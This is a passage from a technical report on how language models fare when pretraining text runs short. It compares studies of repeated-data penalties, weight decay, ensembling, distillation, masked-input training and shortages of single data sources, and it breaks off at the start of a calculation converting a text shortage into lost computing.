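Repeating training text can make a model worse. Chai and Xiong could compare 80 runs on repeated text directly with a single pass over the same text, and 21 did worse, including every run with z above about 11. A saturating formula cannot describe these runs, because it always gives repeats a value between zero and that of new text. Fitted to the whole grid, it had a typical error of 13 per cent, against 3 per cent for a formula with an added penalty.

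Chai and Xiong used no weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues used a fixed 0.1 for the runs that the saturating formula fitted badly. When they raised it to 1.0, the formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in the repeated runs, up from 58 per cent. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, and their runs levelled off. The results therefore differ largely because the training methods did. A developer who keeps an ordinary recipe and repeats its text many times will probably see the loss rise, while one who tunes the recipe and is willing to stop will see the gains fade. The second case is more realistic for forecasting the effect of a text shortage, since a company spending heavily on a run has good reason to tune it.

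The size of the penalty varies even more than its shape. Lovelace and colleagues also fitted their simplest formula to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs and got P = 0.003, an eighth of the value for their own runs at ordinary weight decay. Chai and Xiong's coefficient is roughly 0.06 when converted to loss per token. These estimates differ by a factor of about twenty, even though the studies agree on the form of the penalty. The corpora, model sizes, and numbers of epochs all differ, so a coefficient from one recipe needs a few test runs before it is used in another.

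### Larger models or more passes

Muennighoff and colleagues recommend favouring more epochs over more parameters. Lovelace and colleagues, who recommend the reverse, trace the disagreement to the constants in the Chinchilla law. The earlier study took its constants from data in the original Chinchilla paper instead of fitting them to its own one-epoch runs, which repeat no data. Those constants explained only 71 per cent of the variation in the runs. Refitting them to the runs raised the figure to 99 per cent. The term that made extra parameters lose their value then had almost no effect, and the advice changed to favouring parameters.

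The smaller model with more passes won the direct test, but the refit suggests a reason besides repetition. The larger model had about 21 training tokens per parameter, which is too few for that corpus and code according to the refit, while the smaller one had 38. With the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to those runs, the smaller model should win by about 0.005 even if every repeated token counted as new. The measured gap was 0.017, so this accounts for only part of it. Still, a single pair of models, one of which had too few training tokens for its size, is weak evidence that repetition itself favours smaller models.

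The best use of extra computing also depends on how severe the shortage is. The prescribed runs in Lovelace and colleagues' table used about 130 to 270 times the computing at the onset point. In a milder shortage, Chai and Xiong's fit divides extra computing roughly equally between larger models and more epochs, with parameters and epochs each growing as the square root of computing. The best runs have 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter, slightly below the 25 that is best with new text. A developer who treated every repeat as new would pick a model up to a fifth too small, but would lose at most 0.002 bits per byte. Beyond the range of their grid, Chai and Xiong expect extra computing to favour larger models and fewer epochs, as Lovelace and colleagues do. Little therefore remains in dispute about mild shortages, and for severe ones the better evidence favours larger models.

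### Whether larger models tolerate less repetition

Much of the conflict over model size arises because experiments hold different things constant. Under Chai and Xiong's rule, size matters only through z, which can grow or stay nearly constant as the model grows. They ran an experiment of each kind, and these are the results on web text.

| Held constant as the model grows | Effect on z | What they measured |
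|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens, at 1 billion | Grows with the model | The best number of epochs fell from 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion |
| Unique tokens per parameter, at 2.5 | Falls slightly | The best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters |
| Training tokens per parameter, at 20, with half of them from text repeated eight times | Falls slightly | The cost against new text fell by a third from 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters |

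A larger model trained on the same corpus has fewer unique tokens for each parameter, so it can make fewer useful passes over the text. For this reason, Lovelace and colleagues found that larger models overfit faster when they compared models of different sizes on corpora of the same length. The effect nearly disappears if the corpus grows with the model. A developer short of text does face the effect, because its models grow while its corpus stays the same size.

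This does not explain the result of Qin and colleagues. Their formula has separate terms for unique tokens per parameter and for model size, and the ceiling falls as models grow even when unique tokens per parameter stay constant. The ceiling also falls as unique tokens per parameter rise, whereas Chai and Xiong's half-value point comes later as the budget grows. Qin and colleagues count only unique tokens in their ratio and Chai and Xiong count all training tokens, but the two counts rise together for a given number of epochs, so this difference cannot explain the opposite trends.

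Converting both formulas to a half-value point shows where they part. The figures below are in epochs, for model sizes that both studies covered.

| Unique tokens per parameter | Parameters | Qin and colleagues | Chai and Xiong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 million | 25 | 6 |
| 5 | 360 million | 15 | 6 |
| 20 | 100 million | 14 | 10 |
| 20 | 360 million | 9 | 10 |

With 20 unique tokens per parameter, the two laws are fairly close. With 5, they differ by a factor of 2.5 to 4, and the lower values come from the study without weight decay. Models with little text for their size are most prone to memorising, so they have the most to gain from weight decay. Qin and colleagues' tuned weight decay may have improved those runs in particular, which would raise the values in the top rows of their column and could reverse the trend. Chai and Xiong mention the difference in weight decay, but neither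 team tried the other's training recipe.

Chai and Xiong put more weight on the method of calculation. They read the value of a repeat from measured one-epoch curves for each model size, while Qin and colleagues worked backwards from a single fitted law. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that any error in the law carries over into the value of the repeats. Their one-epoch fit has a typical error of about 4 per cent, or around 0.12 in loss for a model with 600 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens. That is large enough to matter, because by the same fit, doubling that model's text would lower its loss by only about 0.18. When Chai and Xiong worked backwards from a fitted law on their own grid, the values showed no consistent trend with tokens per parameter. This makes the downward trend doubtful, though it might still appear if someone measured the tuned runs directly.

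Chai and Xiong's claim that model size has no effect of its own is also uncertain. It holds on their main grid, but in a separate set of runs on mixed text, with a constant number of training tokens, the same fit gave a clear size effect. At equal z, the penalty for repetition was about a third as large for a model ten times larger. Qin and colleagues found the opposite.

The largest run with repeated data in the four studies allows a rough check of the two newer laws. For that 8.7-billion-parameter model, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, both laws predict a loss about 1.6 per cent higher than with new text, after conversion to the same units. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 0.5 per cent, which corresponds to η of about 0.85, where Qin and colleagues' formula gives 0.57. This is one model on one corpus, and it is at least 14 times larger than any model used to fit either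 law. The result gives no sign that large models gain less than small ones from a few extra passes, but it doesn't show what happens at ten or twenty passes.

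## When more computing stops helping on a fixed corpus

Larger models and more passes over the same text can make up for missing data only up to a point. With an ordinary training method, the loss eventually stops falling, and a still larger run produces a worse model. The data shortage is then a hard limit, as a missing power connection is, because extra computing cannot overcome it. Better methods have pushed that point back a long way, so a saturation point is hard to interpret without knowing the training method.

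### The path to saturation on half a billion tokens

Chai and Xiong estimated when more computing stops helping on a corpus of 500 million tokens. At 25 tokens per parameter, one epoch suits a model of 20 million parameters, and C ≈ 6ND puts the onset point at 6 × 10^16 FLOP. For larger budgets, they added their rule for the extra loss from repetition to a Chinchilla-type law fitted to their one-epoch runs, then searched for the split between model size and epochs with the lowest predicted loss. The predicted loss fell as the budget grew, until the model had 164 million parameters and trained for 5.3 epochs. By the same formula, that run takes 6 × 164 million × 2.65 billion, or about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is about 43 times the onset point. Any larger budget gave a higher predicted loss, however they split it within the range of model sizes and epochs they studied.

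Forty-three times the computing goes with only about five epochs because the model grows too. If the developer keeps tokens per parameter at a constant τ, then N = RU/τ, and

C ≈ 6ND = 6R²U²/τ

A single epoch takes 6U²/τ of compute, so the overshoot is R², and the number of epochs, R, is the square root of the overshoot. The table applies this rule to the 500-million-token corpus with τ = 25.

| Overshoot | Computing (FLOP) | Epochs | Parameters |
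|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10^16 | 1 | 20 million |
| 4 | 2.4 × 10^17 | 2 | 40 million |
| 16 | 9.6 × 10^17 | 4 | 80 million |
| 43 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 6.6 | 131 million |

Chai and Xiong's fitted path ends with fewer epochs and a larger model than the last row, because tokens per parameter fall from 22 to 16 along it.

The loss turns upward because the penalty from repeating data grows faster than the benefit of a larger run. Chai and Xiong measure repetition as extra epochs divided by unique tokens per parameter. On this path, that measure rises roughly in proportion to the overshoot, and the penalty rises slightly faster than the measure. Each doubling of the computing budget therefore at least doubles the penalty, while the gain from more parameters and training tokens shrinks each time. At the lowest loss, repetition already adds about 0.04 bits per byte. Another doubling would add about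 as much again, which is more than the benefit of the larger run.

The result looks similar for the two larger corpora that they worked through. The onset and overshoot figures are arithmetic from their numbers.

| Unique tokens | Onset point (FLOP) | Computing at lowest predicted loss | Overshoot | Parameters | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6 × 10^16 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 43 | 164 million | 5.3 |
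| 1 billion | 2.4 × 10^17 | 9.9 × 10^18 | 41 | 297 million | 5.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 5.4 × 10^17 | 2.0 × 10^19 | at least 37 | 361 million | 6.1 |

The last row is only a lower bound, because 361 million parameters was the largest model in the grid.

### Runs that went past the predicted minimum

A fitted surface predicts an overshoot of about 40, but the minimum came later in Chai and Xiong's measured runs. For the 500-million-token corpus, the lowest loss they measured came from a 361-million-parameter model trained for four epochs, which took about 70 times the computing used at the onset point. That run had the largest model and the fewest training tokens per parameter in the grid, so the real minimum could lie outside the grid.

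Their separate runs on a fixed corpus of 1 billion tokens go further. All the runs in this table made four passes over the corpus, and the overshoot is again calculated assuming 25 tokens per parameter at onset.

| Parameters | Overshoot | Loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| 252 million | 23 | 1.007 |
| 511 million | 47 | 0.994 |
| 1 billion | 92 | 0.979 |
| 2 billion | 188 | 0.964 |

Loss was still falling steadily at more than four times the predicted saturation point. These runs used different training settings from the grid, and each row is a single run, but the differences are several times larger than the 0.002 that Chai and Xiong treat as noise. They searched only splits with at least five training tokens per parameter, whereas the 2-billion-parameter model had about two.

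Extra passes would not have helped the 2-billion-parameter model. After eight epochs its loss was back up to 1.009, and after 32 it was 0.50 worse than after one. Since nobody trained a larger model on this corpus, the runs do not show where adding parameters alone would stop helping. For this recipe, 40 is best read as the point where increasing size and passes equally stops helping, and the final limit is at least several times higher.

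### What weight decay changes

These runs used no weight decay. Kim and colleagues studied how far better training methods could take a fixed corpus with unlimited computing. They used 200 million tokens of web text, for which a compute-optimal model would have about 10 million parameters. They began with their "standard recipe", which adds epochs and parameters but leaves weight decay at its usual setting. A 300-million-parameter model improved over the first extra epochs and then got worse. Even when they tuned the number of epochs for each model size, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million.

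Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. The fraction removed is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, multiplied by the weight decay setting. At a learning rate of 0.001, the usual setting of 0.1 removes 0.01 per cent of a parameter's size, and a setting of 3.2 removes 0.32 per cent. A parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it in the same direction. Patterns found in many documents do this constantly, whereas details specific to one passage do it only when that passage is repeated, so memorised detail tends to fade.

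Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together, and kept searching until changing any of the three made the model worse.

| Parameters | Epochs | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings every larger model did better than the one before. The loss followed

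L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. The largest model used about 1,100 times the computing at the onset point, and it was still improving on the smaller ones.

The best setting depends on how scarce the text is. When Xu and colleagues tuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model on several corpora, the best weight decay was 3.2 for 100 million tokens and 0.8 for 400 million. A developer therefore cannot copy a value from a small experiment into a run with more text per parameter, and tuning at full scale takes a lot of computing. Neither team offers a rule for transferring the settings.

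Other changes to the training method have a similar effect. Chai and Xiong tried splitting words into tokens differently on each pass through the text. For a model with 45 million parameters, this raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte at four epochs and lowered it by 0.154 at sixteen. Between four and sixteen epochs, the loss rose by 0.218 in the ordinary run and by only 0.054 in the re-tokenised one. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters, had much less effect. Chai and Xiong trained the same 59-million-parameter model with two common optimisers, and heavy repetition harmed the model with either one.

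### Ensembling and distillation

An ensemble is a group of models that a developer trains separately on the same corpus and then uses together. The members differ only in their random starting parameters and the order in which they see the text. For each prediction, the developer averages the members' scores for every possible next token. Members make partly different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them. Kim and colleagues also point to a theoretical explanation in which text often contains several clues, each enough to make a prediction, and a single model tends to learn only one of them, while different members learn different ones.

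Three 300-million-parameter models, averaged in this way, reach a lower loss than the 3.43 that Kim and colleagues estimate for a single model of unlimited size. The best members for a large ensemble were trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay than the best single model. Each member overfitted more, but the average was better. The estimated limit for an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter members is a loss of 3.27, or 3.17 if the members are also unlimited in size.

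Kim and colleagues ran the standard recipe on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens to find how much text it would need to match each of these losses.

| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Estimated loss limit | Text the standard recipe would need to match the limit | Text it would need to match the best trained run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | – | 200 million |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 460 million (2.29 times) | 420 million (2.09 times) |
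| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 1.03 billion (5.17 times) | 750 million (3.75 times) |

The multiples are large because loss falls slowly as text is added. In the fits, the part of the loss above about 1.9 is inversely proportional to roughly the 0.24 power of corpus size, so doubling the text removes only about 15 per cent of that part. Lowering the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 means removing about 31 per cent of it, which takes roughly five times the text.

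The last column is the more reliable of the two because it describes models that exist. The 5.17 comes from fitting one curve to ensembles of up to five members to estimate an infinite ensemble, then another to four model sizes to estimate an infinite model. Random variation between runs matters less. Across three seeds, the estimated limit for strong weight decay moved by at most 0.02, equivalent to about 5 per cent more or less text. Kim and colleagues fitted curves across their four corpus sizes and found nearly the same exponent for all three recipes, so they expect the multiples to hold for larger corpora. But their largest corpus was 1.6 billion tokens, and a frontier developer's is thousands of times larger.

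An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computing to train and to run as one of its members. Distillation removes most of the computing needed to run it. The developer has the ensemble generate a large amount of text, then trains a single model, the student, on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. An ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models had a loss of 3.32. A student with 300 million parameters reached 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size without distillation, so the student kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

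Distillation also worked with a single teacher of the same size as the student, which is surprising because the generated text cannot contain facts that the teacher never saw. Kim and colleagues suggest that the student in effect combines the teacher with a model trained from a new starting point. Keeping the real text in the mixture matters because several earlier studies found that models trained only on generated text deteriorate.

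The gains carried over to simple tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the best ensemble beat the best model from the standard recipe by about 9 per cent. Kim and colleagues also continued the training of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 per cent for one model that used the full 73 billion. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. Part of that saving did not come from the ensemble, because a smaller batch size alone had raised the 4-billion-token run from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent, while the run on the full text kept its original settings. Strong weight decay did not help here.

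### Masked inputs

Earlier studies had found that masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, make better use of scarce text. Xu and colleagues found the same when they trained on 100 million tokens with the usual weight decay of 0.1. A 257-million-parameter diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60, and an ordinary next-token model reached 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the two are about level. Most of the diffusion model's advantage had come from comparing it with a poorly tuned next-token model.

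Hiding tokens still helped. In masked-input regularisation, the model trains on each passage twice at every step, once as written and once with a random share of the tokens hidden, up to half. It predicts the next token both times, and the masked copy counts 0.4 times as much as the clean one. The method needs more computing per step but doesn't change the finished model's structure. Xu and colleagues argue that a large model can memorise a passage by recognising its opening words, and that hiding some of those words makes the model rely on patterns that also occur elsewhere.

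Masking lowered the loss for all five model sizes and every random seed when added to strong weight decay on 100 million tokens. The reduction grew from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.030 at 1.4 billion, which fits the argument, since larger models memorise more easily. Masking also helped at every size on a corpus of computer code, without any retuning of settings. The evidence from downstream tests is weaker. The largest gain was ten percentage points on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the model without masking had scored 45 per cent on them, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

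Xu and colleagues then estimated the loss of an unlimited model for four corpora, with and without masking.

| Unique tokens | Limit with strong weight decay | Limit with masking as well | Masking is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.30 | 3.28 | 1.06 times the text |
| 200 million | 3.05 | 2.96 | 1.34 times |
| 300 million | 2.92 | 2.84 | 1.28 times |
| 400 million | 2.83 | 2.75 | 1.29 times |

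Their summary figure of about 1.3 applies to the three larger corpora and depends on which law is used to calculate the limits in the second column. For 300 million tokens, four laws gave values between 1.17 and 1.55. The losses are not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 3.43 for 200 million tokens, because the two teams used different architectures and learning-rate schedules.

### Why the additive law fits badly here

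The second column of that table comes from SoftQ, which Xu and colleagues proposed as an alternative to the additive Chinchilla law. When a corpus grows from 100 to 400 million tokens, the two fitted laws predict different benefits from the extra text.

| Parameters | Fall in loss, additive law | Fall in loss, SoftQ |
|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The measured gaps widen with model size, as SoftQ predicts. The additive law can't capture this widening, so it overstates the value of text for small models and understates it for large ones.

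SoftQ is based on the idea that language consists of many skills, some needed often and others rarely. A model can learn only as many skills as its parameters have room for, and only those that occur often enough in the corpus. Once either model size or data limits learning, increasing the other helps little.

SoftQ also fits data collected by Kim and colleagues, with a typical error of 0.008, against 0.040 for the additive law. The fitted value of ρ, which sets how much the scarcer input dominates, was 0.80 on Xu and colleagues' runs and 1.45 on those of Kim and colleagues. Both are well above α, the value at which the formula becomes a plain sum (0.14 in one fit and 0.59 in the other), so the inputs interact in both sets of runs, though how sharply the scarcer one dominates differs. It makes sense to try both values of ρ when using the formula for a much larger corpus.

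### The Slowrun benchmark

A public benchmark tests how far such methods can go by giving entrants 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing and time. The lowest loss on held-out text wins. According to qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), by 19 March 2026 an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in all, had matched the loss a standard model would need 1 billion tokens to reach. This tenfold gain in data efficiency took a few weeks.

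This multiple is about twice the limit that Kim and colleagues estimated for 200 million tokens, and it comes from a trained ensemble rather than an extrapolation. However, the benchmark's organisers reported it, and it depends on the baseline as much as on the winning entry. The diffusion comparison shows how much an undertuned baseline can exaggerate a new method's advantage. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal model for 100 million tokens has 5 million parameters. The ensemble had 3,600 times as many, so each pass by all its members took 3,600 times the computing at the onset point.

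### Why a better recipe still has a floor

With ordinary weight decay, computing beyond a certain point makes the model worse. With a tuned recipe, the loss keeps falling toward a floor, so strictly speaking there is no saturation point, and a forecaster has to choose a threshold. If a developer stops when doubling the model's size lowers the loss by less than 0.01, Kim and colleagues' formula for strong weight decay puts this point at about 2.5 billion parameters, or an overshoot of roughly 2,000 with eight epochs. That is about 50 times the overshoot of 40 in Chai and Xiong's fits, but the two definitions differ, and the estimate extrapolates slightly beyond the largest model that Kim and colleagues trained.

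The floor matters more than the exact threshold. By the same formula, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss is within 0.04 of the floor for its recipe, so adding parameters could lower it by no more than that. Doubling the corpus would lower the floor by about 0.23. Xu and colleagues estimate almost the same fall, from 3.05 to 2.83, between 200 and 400 million tokens. Once a recipe is this close to its floor, even a modest amount of new text lowers the loss more than any amount of computing used to train larger models.

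Developers can lower the floor by changing the recipe. Ensembling, for example, brought it from 3.43 to 3.17. The measured floors are therefore limits of particular methods, and each new method that lowers the floor uses something in the text that earlier ones missed. Nobody knows how low the best possible method would go, but any method has some floor, because a model cannot learn facts that its corpus neither contains nor implies. The improvements also come from research rather than spending, so a developer that reaches the floor of its best recipe cannot schedule the next improvement as it would a delivery of chips.

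## When only one kind of data is short

Most of the experiments so far treated all the tokens in a corpus as interchangeable. Real corpora mix web pages with code, mathematics, scientific papers and many languages, in very unequal amounts. A chip that can train on web prose can train on code just as well, so a power shortage affects every kind of text in a run, while a text shortage may affect only one.

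Suppose a run uses 10 trillion training tokens, 5 per cent of them mathematics, and the developer has only 50 billion unique tokens of mathematics. The number of passes over a scarce source is

r = h × D / U

where h is the source's share of the training tokens and U is its own unique tokens. Here the model makes 10 passes over the mathematics, although the corpus as a whole averages 1.05 passes. A forecast based on the total would find no shortage. Formulas for choosing the mixture can miss it too. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) assumes that no source ever repeats, and acknowledges that this is unrealistic for very scarce, high-quality sources.

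### Code tolerates less repetition than prose

Chai and Xiong ran their experiment with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter on code from GitHub as well as on web pages from the public archive CommonCrawl. On web pages, training for 12 epochs was still better than training for one at every model size, by 0.014 to 0.043 bits per byte. On code, 12 epochs were worse than one by 0.16 to 0.25 bits per byte. The best number of epochs for code was between 2.5 and 3.1, compared with about four for web pages.

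They link the difference to entropy, which measures how unpredictable a source is. Their version, unigram entropy, looks only at how often each token occurs:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is each token's share of the text. A source with four equally common tokens has an entropy of 2 bits per token. If one token makes up 70 per cent of the text and the other three 10 per cent each, the entropy falls to about 1.4 bits. Code has low entropy because programmers use the same keywords, brackets and indentation over and over.

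To test the link, Chai and Xiong trained a separate 59-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens from each of seven sources. All seven models improved through four or eight epochs. By 16 epochs, the loss on GitHub, the source with the lowest entropy, had risen 0.16 above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen. Across the sources, the correlation between entropy and the size of the rise was −0.89. A low-entropy corpus probably contains less to learn per token, so the model starts learning the details of particular files after fewer passes.

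Seven sources with one run per setting cannot show that entropy is the cause. Hidden duplicates may contribute. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* that programmers copy example code and whole projects, so a code corpus may hold less unique text than its token count suggests. The differences between sources appear only after several passes. With 1 billion unique tokens from each of five sources, including GitHub, a second epoch gave 98 to 101 per cent of the gain from doubling the unique text.

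### Spreading the repeats

When Chai and Xiong mixed new text with a repeated subset, the fitted penalty for repetition grew as the subset's share of the training tokens to the power 1.63. Doubling that share therefore roughly triples the penalty if the subset's extra passes per unique token per parameter stay the same. Doubling that ratio instead raises the penalty by only about 45 per cent.

For CommonCrawl, a developer can make an estimated 2.7 × f^−0.87 passes over the subset before the loss rises by 0.01 bits per byte, where f is the subset's share of the training tokens. That gives five passes when the subset supplies half the tokens and 11 when it supplies a fifth. The estimate comes from models of 59 million to 2 billion parameters and depends on the chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.005, the two figures fall to about three and seven.

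Repeating a small subset of the data many times hurts a model more than repeating a larger subset fewer times. Chai and Xiong compared two runs with the same model and the same numbers of training tokens and unique tokens. One drew half its tokens from a subset seen twice, and the other drew a third from a smaller subset seen four times. The second run was worse by 0.004 bits per byte on average, and worse in all 18 paired comparisons.

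The order of the repeats matters far more. Replaying each portion of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46, whereas shuffling the order of portions within each epoch changed it by less than 0.01. Consecutive replay also makes a common check for memorisation unreliable. The check measures the gap between a model's loss on text it has seen and on text it has not. For a 511-million-parameter model trained for eight passes, consecutive replay shrank this gap from 0.10 to 0.005 but raised the loss on unseen text, so a developer relying on the gap would have preferred the worse model.

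### A small subset repeated many times

Repeated text can do damage out of proportion to its amount. Hernandez and colleagues trained each model on 100 billion tokens, and in their main experiment 10 per cent of these came from a repeated subset. An 800-million-parameter model did almost as badly as one with 340 million parameters when the subset was 0.1 per cent of the training tokens and the model saw it 100 times. The repetition did little harm when the subset was much larger and seen only a few times, or tiny and seen thousands of times.

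They explain this as a trade-off between memorising and generalising. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 on new text, a model half that size has about 2.2, and a memorised passage has a loss near zero. If memorising the repeated tenth uses up half the model's capacity, the average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0. Training therefore favours memorising, even though the model gets worse on everything else. The harm is greatest when the repeated subset is of intermediate size, because a large subset is too big to memorise and a tiny one takes up little capacity.

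All the models in that study trained on the same number of tokens, which left the small ones heavily overtrained. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, 2026) repeated the experiment with token budgets scaled to model size. They trained six models of 34 to 344 million parameters on 5 to 80 tokens per parameter, though the larger models covered only part of that range. They kept the repeated share at 10 per cent and varied how many times the model saw each repeated document, up to 20,000. Loss was again highest at an intermediate count, where it was 1.0 to 4.2 per cent above the loss of a run without repeats.

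| Parameters | Most damaging number of repeats | Size of the repeated subset | Computing lost at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 1,400 | about 50,000 tokens | 19 per cent |
| 344 million | about 155 | about 4.5 million tokens | 33 per cent |

The last column, for runs with 20 tokens per parameter, shows that a run without repeats could have reached the same loss as the larger model with 67 per cent of the computing. Since only 10 per cent of the computing went on repeated text, the larger model would have done better without the repeats. The conversion relies on a curve with three constants fitted to six runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues treat the exact percentages as point estimates.

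As models grew, the number of repeats that did the most damage fell almost in proportion to their size. If the trend continued, that number would be about six for a model with 10 billion parameters and one at about 60 billion, where the trend no longer means anything. Chudnovsky and colleagues do not offer it as a forecast for very large models, but it suggests that larger models are harmed most by larger collections of data repeated fewer times, so a developer cannot assume that a repeat count that is safe for a small model will be safe for a larger one.

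### Repeating a scarce source on purpose

Both of those experiments repeated a sample of ordinary text and measured the loss on ordinary text, but a developer who repeats a scarce source wants the model to do better on that source. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, tested this in more than 2,000 runs on models of 101 to 805 million parameters. They mixed limited amounts of German, French, Swahili, mathematics or scientific papers with plentiful general text and measured the loss on the scarce kind. The best number of passes over the scarce data rose with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20, far more than the four often recommended for a whole corpus.

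A repeated German token can teach a model less German than a new German token would, but still more than a new English token would. New general text also reduces overfitting. Larger models overfitted sooner and did best with fewer passes over the scarce source, but they still reached a lower loss on it than smaller models did.

A developer can sometimes get more of the scarce data by loosening the criteria for what counts. Sedova and colleagues used a quality filter to select the best 1 per cent of a web corpus, about 26 million tokens, and then tried broader selections. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with the narrow selection and 2.33 with one that extended to the top 10 per cent. The same approach might work for mathematics, where a developer could add physics and engineering pages, but it is harder for a language with few written texts.

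Small experiments can give misleading results about scarce sources. In the earlier example, a trial at a thousandth of the scale would need only 500 million of the 50 billion mathematics tokens, so it would never repeat any, while the full run would make 10 passes. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this as one reason mixtures chosen in small trials fail at full scale. Shrinking the mathematics supply by the same factor as the run, to 50 million tokens, fixes this because the trial then also makes 10 passes.

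A number of passes that suits a small model can be too many for a larger one if the scarce source stays the same size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026), 80 per cent of the training tokens came from a fixed pool of 100 million tokens. On mathematical text, 16 passes beat eight for a 50-million-parameter model, but for a 520-million-parameter model, eight passes gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 and used half the computing. On medical papers and court decisions, using the best count from an 80-million-parameter model to train a 520-million-parameter model raised the loss by 0.85 and 2.49 respectively. Increases this large reflect an extreme shortage, about 0.2 unique tokens per parameter, but their direction agrees with the rule that larger models tolerate fewer passes over a fixed corpus.

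### What average loss can miss

Repeating the training data cannot supply a fact that the data lacks, and the average loss on test text may not show the gap. Researchers usually take the test text from the same collection as the training text, so a subject missing from one is likely to be missing from the other.

Even when the test text covers a subject, the subject may make up too little of it for a shortage to noticeably change the average loss. Suppose a specialist field makes up 0.01 per cent of the test tokens, and a lack of training text raises the model's loss on that field from 1.5 to 3.0. The average loss rises by 0.0001 × 1.5, or 0.00015. That is about a fortieth of the smallest difference that Chai and Xiong treat as real, after converting their figure to loss per token. They measured only loss on held-out text, and name tests of ability as a next step.

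The best evidence that loss is a good guide to benchmark performance comes from Qin and colleagues, who tested their models trained on new, repeated and paraphrased text. They measured accuracy on tasks such as reading comprehension and sentence completion. Models this small almost always fail at school mathematics, trivia and programming, so for those tasks they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. On every task, the results fell on a single curve when plotted against the loss on held-out text. A model that reached a given loss by repeating text did about as well as one that reached it with new text.

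Hernandez and colleagues found that test loss can understate the harm from repeated training data. They tested copying by giving models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel 11 times in a row. When 3 per cent of the training tokens were repeats, and the data was repeated the most damaging number of times, models copied as badly as models a third of their size, but their general test loss was only as bad as that of a model up to 15 per cent smaller. The repeats also damaged induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it.

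Differences in training method probably explain much of the conflict. Qin and colleagues repeated or paraphrased the whole corpus and tuned weight decay, whereas Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small subset at the rate that did the most harm. Loss is therefore a reasonable stand-in for ability when a developer makes a few passes over the whole corpus, but a riskier one when the developer repeats a small expert collection a hundred times. Qin and colleagues also drew all their text from the same mixture of sources, so their result does not cover a corpus that is short of one kind of data.

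### Comparing each kind, then the total

A developer can apply the onset calculation to each kind of text. A source with U unique tokens and a share h of the run starts to repeat when the run exceeds U/h tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, its onset point is

C = 0.3 × (U/h)²

The table applies this to a run of 40 trillion tokens, or about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The shares and supplies are invented for illustration.

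| Kind of text | Share of the run | Unique tokens available | Passes | Onset point (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web prose | 85% | 60 trillion | 0.6 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| Code | 10% | 2 trillion | 2 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Mathematics | 4% | 0.2 trillion | 8 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| A small language | 1% | 0.02 trillion | 20 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Total | 100% | 62 trillion | 0.6 | 1.2 × 10^27 |

Going by its total supply of text, this developer could more than double its computing before running short, but its mathematics text ran short at about a sixtieth of its current computing. Whether a shortage of one kind matters depends on what the model is for. A company building a coding assistant should look first at the code row, where two passes probably do little harm, while a company serving speakers of the small language already has a serious shortage.

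For each kind of data that matters, the developer then needs a separate test set, a few ability tests, and trial runs at several model sizes to find how many passes help. If the table shows more passes than that, the developer can give the source a smaller share, broaden its definition, pay for new writing or generate synthetic text. The total amount of data still matters, because plentiful new prose allowed Sedova and colleagues' models to make 15 to 20 passes over a scarce source. Once the prose repeats as well, models can probably make fewer useful passes over the scarce sources.

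## Turning a data shortage into lost computing

A developer that gets power for only half its chips loses half its computing. A text shortage is harder to measure, but it can also be expressed as lost computing. The effective compute of a run on scarce text is the amount of computing that a run with unlimited new text would have needed to reach the same loss.

### The calculation

1. Find the onset point, which is 0.3 × U² FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter.
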